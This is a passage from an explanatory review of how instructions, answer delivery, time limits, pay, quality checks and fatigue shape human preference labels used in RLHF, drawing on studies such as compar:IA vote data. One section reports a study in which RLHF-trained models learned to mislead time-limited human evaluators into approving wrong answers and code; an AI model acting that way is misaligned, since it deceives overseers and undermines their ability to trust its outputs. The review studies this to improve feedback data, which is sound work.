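Because the researchers knew the true point values, they could check what the algorithm learned without relying on more choices. They had it learn values from each set of choices, worked out the best way to drive according to those values, and counted how often driving that way earned a near-optimal number of true points.

Showing people the figures led to near-optimal driving more often for both rules, at nearly every amount of data. Training people in regret also led to it more often, but training them in partial return did not, even though it had made their choices fit the algorithm's assumption much better.

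Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace this failure to the paths they showed. Suppose the algorithm overestimates the value of every move by 2 points. The totals for two three-move paths then both rise by 6, so the difference between them stays the same and no choice between them can reveal the error. But a move that loses 1 point now seems to earn 1, so the best plan seems to be to drive around forever. Only pairs in which one path ends early can expose the mistake, and this experiment had too few of the right kind. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, with labels generated by the rule itself, the learned values led to good driving more often.

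A test on held-out choices between paths of equal length would not have revealed this error, however well people followed the rule. Making raters' choices fit an algorithm's assumption more closely removes one source of error, but the items still have to contain the information the algorithm needs.

Rewording the question appeared to improve the learned values for both rules in the original game, and training in regret appeared to improve them in the new game. In two of these cases the choices had not moved measurably towards the target rule, so the improvement may have had another cause. The researchers judged these results by looking at the curves, without statistical tests.

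### Influence as a tool

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see such influence as a useful part of RLHF. In their view, it changes how people express their values but not the values themselves. Every preference model simplifies, and some are much easier to learn from than others, so it may make sense to ask people for judgments the algorithm can use. Every protocol influences raters anyway, since even raters asked "Which path do you prefer?" must decide what "prefer" means. On this view, it is better to choose the influence deliberately and tell raters what to report.

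Training raters to follow a rule risks fitting people to the algorithm. Their labels make the algorithm's assumption look correct, whether or not the rule reflects what they care about. The study found some evidence of this. After training, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Untrained participants also followed regret more often than partial return. Those trained in partial return were therefore giving many answers they wouldn't have given on their own, which can't be detected from their choices alone.

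This did little harm in the game, because partial return is a fact about a path, and participants could report it accurately even if they didn't think it was the best way to judge driving. A rater who judges chatbot answers has no table of point values. If the instructions say that the better answer is the one with fewer errors, the rater may compare only the errors and not report that an answer was useless. The developer has then replaced part of the rater's judgment with a rule, much as detailed guidelines did in the hate-speech experiment.

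It is therefore easiest to tell expressing a value from changing it when evidence outside the labels can show which happened, as the real points did here. Without such evidence, a developer can at least ask raters how often they disagreed with the rule, as this study did, and collect some judgments under a neutral question for comparison.

Partial return and regret mostly coincide when raters judge a single reply, as they do in most chatbot training. They differ when raters judge part of a longer process, such as the first few steps of an AI agent's work. An agent that quickly produces a rough result may have achieved more so far than one that has spent its time reading the documentation, but may also be further from a good final result. Raters asked "Which has done better?" could judge by either measure, and if they choose different ones, a single preference model can't fit their labels.

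Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could collect both kinds of judgment. Choices based on partial return can teach a model that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while choices based on regret can teach it that buying the ticket was a mistake. The developer would have to record which question produced each label, because a reward model trained on both kinds of label without that record would learn only an average of the two.

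## The same answer, streamed or shown at once

Instructions, screen layouts and feedback protocols all change the rater's task, but the way an answer is delivered can change while the task and the text stay the same. Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the words as the model writes them. A system can also store an answer and, at almost no cost, show it all at once to the next person who asks the same question.

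In 2026 a French government website began choosing at random whether to stream answers or show them all at once. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used the site's public records to measure the effect on votes. They found that people were much less likely to vote for an answer that appeared all at once, even when the words were identical.

The website, compar:IA, belongs to the Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate. A visitor types a prompt, and two anonymous chatbots answer side by side. The visitor can then vote for one answer or call them equal, and can tick reasons from a short list. The site then reveals which models wrote the answers. Visitors need no account and receive no pay. The team tells them that their votes help refine future models, and Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, name RLHF as one use for the data. They surveyed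 people who had requested access to the data, and 32% of the 25 who replied reported using it to train models.

### How the lottery worked

On 16 March 2026 the site started storing chatbots' answers to opening prompts to save money. Suppose a visitor asks for the capital of France and gets an answer from model X. If another visitor types the same question within 48 hours and also gets model X, the site chooses at random between having the model write a new answer and showing a stored one, which Chen and colleagues call a replay. The site chooses separately for each side of the screen, so a visitor can see two new answers, two replays or one of each.

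The developers meant replays to look like streaming, so their code sent the stored text in about 15 pieces with 0.2-second pauses. But a flaw ended the pause whenever the other chatbot produced more text. The median replay therefore took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for fresh answers to the same set of prompts, and visitors often saw a finished answer beside one that was still appearing. The replay didn't start much earlier than the other answer, because the site showed neither until both models had begun.

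Termignon and colleagues, who run the site, had expected that faster answers might seem more fluent or reliable. If so, replays should have won more votes than fresh answers.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Chen and colleagues compared replays with fresh answers to the same prompt. Comparing all replays with all fresh answers would be misleading, because only a repeated prompt can produce a replay, and repeated prompts were often short questions or class exercises. Ten repeated prompts account for 62% of the answers in the lottery.

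The researchers first had to identify the answers for which the site had chosen at random between a fresh response and a stored one. The public data mark replays, but not the fresh answers that could have been replays. The researchers applied the site's own matching rule to its logs and found 11,699 answers for which a stored version should have been available. Of these, 65% were replays. The reconstruction is imperfect because the public logs omit some conversations. For 6% of all replays, the logs contain no earlier answer that the site could have stored.

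The draw seems to have been random. Among answers from the same model to the same prompt, replays were only 1.3% longer than fresh answers, and they were no more likely to be shown to experienced visitors or at a particular time of day.

The main analysis uses 1,005 decisive votes (votes that picked a winner) from conversations with at least one answer in the lottery. It compares votes on the same prompt and adjusts for the pair of models, the week and which of the two answers had a stored version. Replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.4 points and a 95% interval of about 17 to 34 points. In the 474 decisive votes between a replay and a fresh answer, the replay won 22% of the time.

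Stored answers were sometimes out of date, for example when visitors asked for today's date, but the penalty was still 24.7 points without prompts that depend on the date or on current events. It was 24.3 points without the prompt that drew the most votes. The share of replays rose from 42% to 74% in early April, probably because the developers changed a setting, but the penalty was similar before (24.1 points) and after (27.1 points).

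A replay could also affect who votes, but Chen and colleagues found no detectable change in how many visitors voted. Voters called the two answers equal in 36% of votes overall, and having exactly one replay lowered that share by about 10 points. If a tie counts as half a win, the penalty is still large, at 15.9 points.

The effect looks much smaller across all conversations, because most visitors left without picking a winner. Among all answers in the lottery, a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points and raised its chance of losing by 2.3. But reward models usually train only on decisive votes, so their training data would contain the larger effect.

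### Following identical texts

Answers to the same prompt can still differ in wording, and wording affects votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found in *What Wins a Vote?* that visitors to compar:IA tend to favour longer answers, bold text and varied vocabulary. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared votes on identical text.

The researchers could compare the same text in both forms because a replay copies an answer that an earlier visitor had watched the model write. They found 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. On average, a text won 57% of its votes when the site streamed it and 29% when the site showed it at once. Some of the opposing answers were also replays, so the researchers adjusted for this in a regression with more votes, which put the penalty for showing an answer at once at 29.8 points.

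This comparison rules out differences in wording, but it lacks the random draw. The first visitor to get a text always saw it streamed, so the two groups of voters came at different times, with a median gap of 0.9 hours. For the 44 texts whose every appearance had been in the lottery, the penalty was 28.2 points (standard error 9.1). The two comparisons have different weaknesses but give similar results, so it is hard to attribute the penalty to anything but delivery.

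### The reasons voters gave

Visitors could tick reasons for their vote, but the reasons they ticked were misleading about the cause. The table shows how a replay changed the share of votes with each result or reason, compared with a fresh answer. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Same prompt | Identical text |
|---|---|---|
| Won a decisive vote | −25.8 points (4.4) | −29.8 points (2.8) |
| "Complete" | −21.0 (5.2) | −23.2 (3.5) |
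| "Useful" | −6.3 (4.8) | −9.1 (3.1) |
| "Superficial" | +12.7 (4.0) | +12.2 (3.0) |
| "Incorrect" | +8.0 (2.9) | +7.0 (2.1) |

Showing a text faster can't make it less complete or less accurate. But a developer who read these reasons would conclude that the replays had omissions and errors, and would look for the fault in the text.

This is partly because the site's list has no option for how an answer appeared. The seven options are useful, complete, creative, clear formatting, incorrect, superficial and instructions not followed. A voter put off by a sudden block of text could only tick something else or nothing. Chen and colleagues also caution that the reasons show how voters justified a choice, not necessarily what they believed about any particular claim. An open question might have brought out some complaints about delivery, but only from voters who noticed that it had affected them.

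### Contrast, effort and ease of reading

Voters may have penalized replays partly because the answer beside them was visibly being written. Visitors could also give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single answer. When both answers were fresh, 5.6% of answers got a thumbs-up. For a replay, the rate was 3.0 points lower when the other answer was fresh and 1.4 points lower when the other was also a replay. The contrast with a fresh answer therefore seems to account for about half of the drop, but replays also got fewer thumbs-up without it.

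One explanation for the rest is the labour illusion. In experiments with travel and dating websites, people valued a service more when they could watch it work, even though the results were the same. An answer that appears instantly may look as if no work went into it. Another possibility is that people find text easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace, and skim it when it appears all at once.

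These explanations can't be separated using the votes, because a replay changed several things at once, including the speed of the text and the time readers had to follow it. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that tells some readers that software sets the pace of the text, regardless of how much work the model did. If the penalty shrinks for these readers, inferred effort is the more likely explanation.

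On 12 October 2026, the site's developers merged a change that lets each answer stream at its own pace. If replays now pause as intended, a long stored answer should take about three seconds to appear. Comparing votes from before and after the change could show whether streaming an answer even this briefly reduces the penalty.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond short, repeated questions. The penalty was 19 points for short answers, 34 for medium ones and 48 for long ones, but the first two estimates are imprecise, and a test for a steady increase with length was inconclusive. The site's visitors are mostly French speakers, and many are students.

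### When streamed answers take longer

If people credit visible effort, they might also prefer a streamed answer that takes longer. Chen and colleagues studied this in 324,029 compar:IA conversations from February 2025 to May 2026, using only fresh answers. The median answer took 20 seconds.

Harder questions and longer answers take more time, so long waits can't simply be compared with short ones. The researchers calculated how much longer each answer took than was usual for its model and length, then looked at how slow the same model was for other visitors that day. When a model's provider is busy, everyone's answers slow down, so these slowdowns should be unrelated to the content of a particular answer. This assumption doesn't hold exactly, since models wrote slightly less reasoning text on congested days.

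In 80,205 decisive votes, the slower answer had no detectable advantage. The congestion-based estimate is that doubling the time an answer takes lowers its chance of winning by 2.0 percentage points (95% interval from a loss of 5.4 to a gain of 1.4). This makes a large gain unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate loss. Without adjustment for which model was on the left, the estimated loss was about 4.6 points.

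Longer waits did make visitors less likely to continue, an effect that votes couldn't capture. Visitors asked a second question in 23% of conversations, and doubling the wait lowered this share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came in the slowest fifth of conversations. A vote compares two answers, so a delay that affects both equally needn't change which one wins, even if it makes the visitor leave. In 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from everyday use, Chen and colleagues also found that slower replies made people less likely to continue.

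A laboratory study found that waiting could improve people's impressions. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in the United States complete three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o. They randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every answer. The text then streamed at the same pace for everyone.

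Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 7. The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 after 2-second delays, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. For usefulness, the average was 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9 seconds. The delay had no clear effect on the other five ratings, including trust, or on how many prompts people sent. Among the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

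These differences are modest, about a third of a standard deviation for thoughtfulness, and how Tan and colleagues selected their final sample may have affected them. They excluded 63 people whose typical delay exceeded the assigned one by more than 20%. This limit allowed 0.4 seconds of extra delay in the 2-second group but 4 seconds in the 20-second group. It may therefore have removed more people with slow connections from the 2-second group, which would make the groups less comparable.

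The two studies are compatible because they changed different parts of the wait. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word, while congestion lengthened the total time to the last word. On compar:IA, a late first word from either model also delayed both answers, because the site waited for both models to begin. If voters took the pause as a sign of thought, they could have credited both answers for it, leaving the vote unchanged. Tan's participants each used one assistant and had nothing to compare it with.

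Nobody has tested whether this difference affects human feedback. If the laboratory result carries over to rating work, a model that starts slowly could earn higher scores from raters who see one answer at a time but gain nothing in side-by-side choices on a screen like compar:IA's.

### What a reward model might learn from these votes

Chen and colleagues measured votes but trained no reward model, so the effect on training can only be inferred. That effect depends on which answers the site replays. As a rough guide, suppose a replay lowers an answer's score by a fixed amount on the reward model's scale. Replays won 22% of decisive votes against fresh answers, so if the texts were evenly matched, this amount is ln(0.78 / 0.22) = 1.27.

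If the site replays every text with the same probability, the penalty mostly acts as noise. If two answers have a true gap of 1.0, 73% of voters would choose A when both arrive the same way. A wins 43% of the votes when only A is a replay and 91% when only B is. With half of all answers replayed, A wins 70% overall, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.85. The better answer still comes out ahead because both answers are replayed equally often.

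Random delivery can still bias a reward model if the penalty depends on the text. Suppose that a replay lowers a long answer's win rate against an equally good fresh one by 34 points, but lowers a short answer's by only 19. If the site replays half of each kind at random, long answers would win only 41% of votes against equally good short ones. The reward model would then learn to prefer short answers because of how the answers were delivered.

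A more obvious bias arises if the site replays some models more often than others. Let ρ_X and ρ_Y be the shares of answers that the site replays for two equally good models, X and Y. If the draws are independent, then

P(X wins) = 0.5 − 0.28 × (ρ_X − ρ_Y)

The 0.28 is the difference between 50% and the 22% that replays won. If the site replays 70% of X's answers and 20% of Y's, X wins 36% of the votes. The reward model's input doesn't include how answers were delivered, but the model can often detect X's style, as the classifier that told five chatbots apart did. It could therefore score that style 0.58 points lower. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that initially used both styles equally often would use X's style about 0.3% of the time if training reached its theoretical optimum.

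Replay rates on compar:IA differed between models. Among the answers in the lottery, replays in any given week came from models about 14% smaller on average than the models that wrote the fresh answers. The bias would be much weaker in the full dataset than in the example, because only about 7% of first answers in these two months were replays, and there were none before March 2026. If two models' overall replay rates differed by 5 points, their votes would shift by only 1.4 points under the formula.

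The site also replays answers to common prompts more often, since rare prompts have no stored answers. This alone doesn't favour either answer in a comparison, because both respond to the same prompt. If the site is equally likely to replay either one, the reward model learns weaker preferences on common prompts but still ranks the answers correctly.

The order can change when only one of the two models has a stored answer. At the later replay rate of 74%, that model would win about 29% of votes against an equally good rival. Conversations with exactly one stored answer made up only 30% of those in the lottery but supplied 64% of the decisive votes. Models that visitors use often are more likely to have a stored answer, so a reward model could learn to score a popular model's style too low on everyday questions but fairly on unusual ones.

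A reward model that had learned this pattern would score better on a random held-out sample of the votes, because the sample would contain the same pattern. Adjusting for the text wouldn't remove it either. The site's public ranking adjusts for length and formatting by default, according to Zilinskas and colleagues, but replaying an answer changes neither. Replays are marked in the data that Chen and colleagues used, so a developer could leave them out of training, or test the reward model only on votes between two fresh answers.

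## Time limits and pay

Visitors to compar:IA can take as long as they like to compare two answers, but a rater who is paid a flat sum per comparison earns less per hour by reading slowly. At $0.50 per comparison, someone who takes two minutes earns $15 an hour and someone who takes four minutes earns $7.50. Paying per comparison therefore pressures raters to hurry even without a deadline. Ghafouri and colleagues list time pressure among the common failures of preference data and recommend realistic time expectations and pay that doesn't penalise careful thought. The advice is sensible, but there is little direct evidence of how deadlines and pay affect preference labels, and even less of how they affect models.

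### Judging answers in three or ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the results under time limits. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run it on their own test cases.

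The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. These evaluators judged each model's output before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced it. The reading model went through RLHF twice, with a different reward model each time. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.

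| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong. After the model was trained on verdicts about arguments, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. If correctness had stayed the same, the first two rows would imply that almost all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. In the first column, evaluators would also have approved about 5 fewer right answers per 100.

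Wen and colleagues then trained the models with a correct reward, given only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. On 160 of the questions, correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. Evaluators' tendency to approve wrong outputs grew much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that errors in the reward caused most of the problem. The comparison is harder to interpret for the reading task, because the correct reward did not improve the model's arguments. Evaluators often found these unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, which the researchers counted as disapproval.

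The study doesn't show that hurried feedback produced the misleading models, because none of the training rewards came from people working under the study's deadlines. The judgments of arguments came from raters with no time limit. Chatbot Arena users set their own pace, though Wen and colleagues suspect that many spend only about a minute. The programming reward involved no raters. The researchers based it on passing two simple tests because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on tests like these.

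The researchers also didn't vary the deadlines, so nobody knows how much smaller the gap would have been with more time. The deadlines were tight. Evaluators used the full three minutes for reading and, on average, at least nine of the ten minutes for programming. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could settle these questions given enough time. The study therefore shows the harm of relying on judgments that people can't verify, but it doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. Its models had about 7 billion parameters and are now far out of date.

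### Changing the time available

An earlier project, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), varied the time limit. Crowdworkers acting as judges answered reading questions with the passage alone, the passage and selected snippets, or the passage, snippets and arguments for the answers. In the first round, they had 60 seconds. Several complained that they couldn't read the arguments in time, so the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half of the next round's questions. Accuracy rose only slightly. In the third round, the researchers compared 90 seconds with 120. Longer limits helped most when judges had only the passage.

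These comparisons came from a small initial group of judges, and even the longest limit was short. The questions also had right answers, so the comparisons show whether hurried people made more mistakes but not whether they favour a particular kind of chatbot answer.

*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) tested three viewing times, the longest 2.5 seconds, on people identifying dog breeds in photographs. A fixed viewing time makes hourly earnings more equal among workers paid by the image. Some people given the longest time would have preferred to answer sooner. When the researchers combined labels from three to six people and required a two-thirds majority, the combined labels stayed accurate under all three limits.

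That result probably won't carry over fully to preference labels. The researchers dropped images without a two-thirds majority, which were probably the harder ones. Majority voting also works best when people make different mistakes. People who misidentify a dog may each name a different breed, but a comparison between two answers has only one wrong choice. If a deadline leads most raters to pick the longer answer when it is worse, majority voting won't correct the mistake.

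Tight deadlines can also raise agreement between raters for the wrong reasons, according to *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of how researchers measure such agreement. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and others in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestions when they had less time.

Records of how long raters took are a poor substitute for an experiment that varies the time limit. People may be slow because they are careful, because the item is hard or because they are doing something else. Among the crowdworkers who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). But in a regression that adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, people who took longer were more accurate, missing fewer errors but raising more false alarms.

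A quick choice can also mean that the rater found it easy. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to train reward models on the strength of preferences as well as their direction. In its data, response time was only weakly related to preference strength, which was estimated from how far raters agreed. The median correlation within one rater's work was −0.08. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest flagging unusually fast labels for review, which makes more sense than discarding them automatically.

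### A bonus for accurate labels

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) varied both pay and instructions. They had 307 people label the same 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible or inaccessible to wheelchair users. A randomly chosen third received clear rules, such as a requirement that ramps have handrails. Another third received an incomplete version of the rules, and the rest received only a vague standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help.

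About half of the people in each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 in base pay. The researchers checked ten randomly chosen labels from each of these people and paid the bonus to anyone with at least eight right.

| | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% | 2.56 seconds |
| Clear rules | 85.6% | 2.95 seconds |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 seconds |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 seconds |

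The bonus made people spend 27% longer on each image but raised accuracy by only about two points. That gain is about twice the typical chance error, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about double the estimate. When the researchers analyzed each set of instructions separately, the bonus had a statistically significant effect only with the clear rules. People given both the clear rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at 86.7% according to the body of the paper and 87.5% according to its abstract.

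The bonus may have had so little effect because it gave people a strong reason not to guess but only a weak reason to be more careful than they already were. Someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten labels right. Someone who gets 78% of labels right has about a 62% chance, and at 80% accuracy the chance is 68%, so the additional care raises the expected bonus by only about 18 pence. If about two thirds of those eligible earned the bonus, the researchers paid roughly £1 for each additional correct label, compared with a base price of 4.5 pence per label.

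It is unclear how large the bonus seemed to participants. The paper describes £4.50 as the payment for the whole study, which makes the bonus two thirds of base pay. But the message to participants gave the base pay as £4.50 per hour, and the labelling took less than five minutes on average. Anyone who took the message literally would have expected the bonus to be several times their base pay.

Part of the improvement from the rules reflects knowing the definition used for scoring, as in the hate-speech experiment with detailed guidelines. One of the researchers had used the same rules to produce the reference labels, so participants without them could lose marks for a reasonable judgment. For instance, someone with the vague standard might call a ramp without a handrail accessible, and the researchers would count this as an error.

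Most of the mistakes were inaccessible entrances labelled as accessible. People given the vague standard labelled 60% of the inaccessible entrances correctly, and those given clear rules labelled 76% correctly. Accuracy on accessible entrances was between 86% and 95%. Half of the photographs showed accessible entrances, but these figures imply that people labelled about 65% of all the photographs as accessible under the vague standard and 60% under the rules. Laux and colleagues warn that an AI system trained on such labels could miss real barriers, but they did not train a model to test this.

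The bonus in the emissions experiment had no consistent effect, but it was worth an average of only 7.5 pence per person, and most people had little hope of winning it. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants were already trying hard and that the task's difficulty limited their accuracy. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators in the reading task $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, but they still made many errors. Every group had this incentive, so its effect is unknown, but money can't help much when people lack the time or knowledge to find the answer.

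Earlier research on bonuses is also mixed. According to the review by Beck and colleagues, some studies found that performance pay made crowdworkers more engaged and others found no effect. Higher fixed pay, which raters receive however carefully they work, did not consistently improve labels.

### Guesses and shortcuts

Whether low effort biases a reward model depends on what raters do when they aren't being careful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a rater who judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses. If p is the probability that a careful rater chooses answer A, then

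P(A chosen) = ηp + (1 − η) × ½ = ½ + η(p − ½)

Like other random error, guessing pulls the share towards 50% without reversing the majority, as long as η is above zero.

Now suppose that careless raters take a shortcut instead of guessing. Let s be the probability that the shortcut picks A:

P(A chosen) = ηp + (1 − η)s

For a rater who always picks the longer answer, s is 1 when A is longer and 0 when it is shorter. Compared with guessing, the shortcut changes the share by (1 − η)(s − ½), and this change depends on a feature in the reward model's input.

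The table shows an invented example in which raters judge 80% of pairs carefully. Answer A is better in every pair and longer in half of them. Careful raters choose it 73% of the time, whatever its length. The last two columns give the values that a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn for being the better answer and for being the longer one.

| What raters do with the other 20% of pairs | A chosen when longer | A chosen when shorter | Learned value of quality | Learned value of length |
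|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge them carefully too | 73% | 73% | 0.99 | 0 |
| Guess | 68% | 68% | 0.77 | 0 |
| Pick the longer answer | 78% | 58% | 0.81 | 0.47 |

Guessing reduces the weight the reward model gives to quality by about a fifth. The shortcut reduces it slightly less, but it also makes the reward model score longer answers higher, even though careful raters ignored length. Under the same training assumptions as in the bread example, a chatbot would write the longer of two equally good answers about 99% of the time.

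If raters use the shortcut more often, the ranking can reverse. Once they use it on about a third of the pairs, the better answer loses its majority whenever it is shorter. If they used it on half, an 80% majority for a short, accurate answer would fall to 40%, as in the hurried-rater example.

Even pure guessing can distort a reward model if raters guess more often on some items than on others. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that η is the same for every pair. Suppose instead that raters guess mostly on pairs of long technical answers, which differ in accuracy, and take care over pairs of short friendly ones, which differ in tone. The better answer still scores higher in both kinds of pair, but the score gap shrinks more for the technical pairs, so the reward model undervalues accuracy relative to tone.

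### Checking whether raters took care

A company can't observe η directly, but it can have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the rater and the expert agree. When the choice is close, careful raters agree with the expert only slightly more often than guessers do. If careful raters and the expert each prefer A with probability 60%, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time and a guesser 50%. The company would need about 2,500 checks for this difference to be twice the standard error.

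Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many checks a company needs to assess a rater reliably. They used four real preference datasets and made the generous assumption that the company knows the true preference probabilities. For three of the datasets, it took roughly 100 to 500 checks per rater. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week and the company assesses everyone weekly, experts would have to check roughly 10% to 50% of the labels, and the company might as well pay them to do the rating instead.

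They propose showing raters some pairs twice instead. Let δ be the probability that a careful rater's second choice is no better than a guess relative to the first. Then

P(same choice twice) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats 95% of choices, one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86%, and a guesser repeats 50%. This test doesn't penalise a rater for unusual tastes. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect δ to be small, but people may be less consistent than that. In the two-session experiment with chatbot answers, participants repeated only 68% of their choices, although some of the changes were to "about the same". δ would be 0.64 if that figure is taken at face value and everyone was careful. Repeated pairs would still reveal more than an expert's opinion on close calls, but the company would need many more repeated pairs.

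The larger weakness is that the test detects guessing but not shortcuts. A rater who always picks the longer answer makes the same choice every time and scores 100%, higher than a careful rater. The model doesn't include such a rater, because every careless rater in it guesses. A company that paid bonuses for consistency would therefore reward raters for using a shortcut that biases its data.

Questions with known answers can catch shortcuts if the company chooses them well. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions should have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. They find candidates by picking the pairs for which an existing reward model's predictions are most certain. In most of the six preference datasets they tested, the predictions for the most certain 10% of pairs matched people's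 labels more than 90% of the time.

An experiment with 90 crowdworkers compared these hidden questions with a common survey check that tells people which option to select. Raters who got all the hidden questions right were more accurate on the ordinary pairs than raters who missed at least one. This gap was larger than the gap between raters who passed the survey check and those who failed it, so the hidden questions were better at identifying accurate raters. The experiment didn't test whether a bonus tied to the hidden questions would make raters more careful.

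This way of choosing questions may fail to catch raters who take shortcuts. A reward model is likely to be most certain when one answer is better in several ways, for example more accurate, more complete and longer, so a rater who looks only at length would pass. To detect this shortcut, a company needs pairs in which the clearly better answer is shorter.

A pass mark also changes how raters behave. In Liu, Cai and colleagues' model, raters weigh their expected pay against the effort of being careful. If more checks make a careful rater almost certain to pass, that rater can relax a little and still expect the bonus, so the benefit of adding checks grows more slowly than one would expect from ordinary statistics.

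Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing quality checks with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. They measure how far each scheme falls short of an ideal in which the company can see how careful raters are. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall by about 56% with the fixed bonus and 75% with proportional pay. Both results assume that the checks measure care. If raters can pass them with a shortcut, proportional pay gives raters a steadier reason to use it.

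### What raters earn and how fast they work

Public information on raters' conditions is mostly about pay. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, reports that on 4 December 2026 the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times the hourly rate of the worst-paying one for the typical kind of AI training work open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, advertised rates ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. These rates may differ from what people earn after unpaid training or waiting. The job board has a commercial interest in the market, and a category as broad as medicine can include jobs that need very different qualifications.

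Pay can be far lower elsewhere. Laux and colleagues describe a 2023 press report that OpenAI outsourced the labelling of violent and abusive text to workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour. OpenAI used the labels to train a safety system for ChatGPT, and the work didn't involve choosing between chatbot answers.

There is less information about deadlines. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union on data workers in the United States, lists time pressure among their problems, along with low wages, unpaid training and unclear evaluation metrics. Such accounts are evidence that raters feel hurried, but they don't show how hurry changes the labels. A brief search of news coverage from 2025 and 2026 found no report that gave a rater's quota in comparisons per hour.

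James recommends setting hourly rates from observed completion times and paying more for harder items. A company that pays by the item could follow this advice by timing a sample of raters on each kind of task. It would then stop penalising raters who are assigned the longest answers, though anyone who reads more slowly than the sample would still earn less.

Searches of the research literature in December 2026 found no study that assigned raters to different deadlines or rates of pay, trained a reward model on each group's labels and compared the results. In July 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk still treated the transfer of such effects into reward models as a possibility to investigate. The image experiment did not train a model, and its 100 photographs would have been too few to train and test a useful one. A study of deadlines would need thousands of pairs of answers, with raters judging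 the same pairs under each deadline.

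## Place in the batch, fatigue and the rater's state

Raters change as they work, even if the screen, instructions and pay stay the same. Someone who compares 200 pairs of answers in a day gains practice and gets tired, judges each pair right after another, and may return the next morning with a slightly different standard. These changes can affect labels in three ways that are easy to confuse.

A position effect depends on how many items the rater has already judged in the session. A contrast effect depends on the item just before, as when a mediocre answer looks worse after an excellent one. Drift is a change in a rater's standard from one day or batch to another. If a rater marks fewer answers as unsafe on Tuesday afternoon than on Monday morning, any of the three could be the reason, or Tuesday's answers may have been safer. The table shows what an analyst needs to tell these causes apart.

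| Effect | Data needed to measure it |
|---|---|
| Position | The order of each rater's work, with the same item early for some raters and late for others |
| Contrast | The order, an independent judgment of each item, and different preceding items for different raters |
| Drift | Dates, rater identifiers, and some of the same items judged on both occasions |

### Fewer labels towards the end of a batch

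Beck and colleagues looked for a position effect in the tweet labels from the five screen layouts. The share of tweets labelled hateful or offensive fell over the course of a batch of 50. The tweets were in random order, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the fall. A straight line fitted to 44,550 sets of labels implies that raters were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

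The line sloped downwards for both labels in all five layouts, though only five of the ten slopes were statistically significant. The implied drop over the batch ranged from less than 1 point to about 7.

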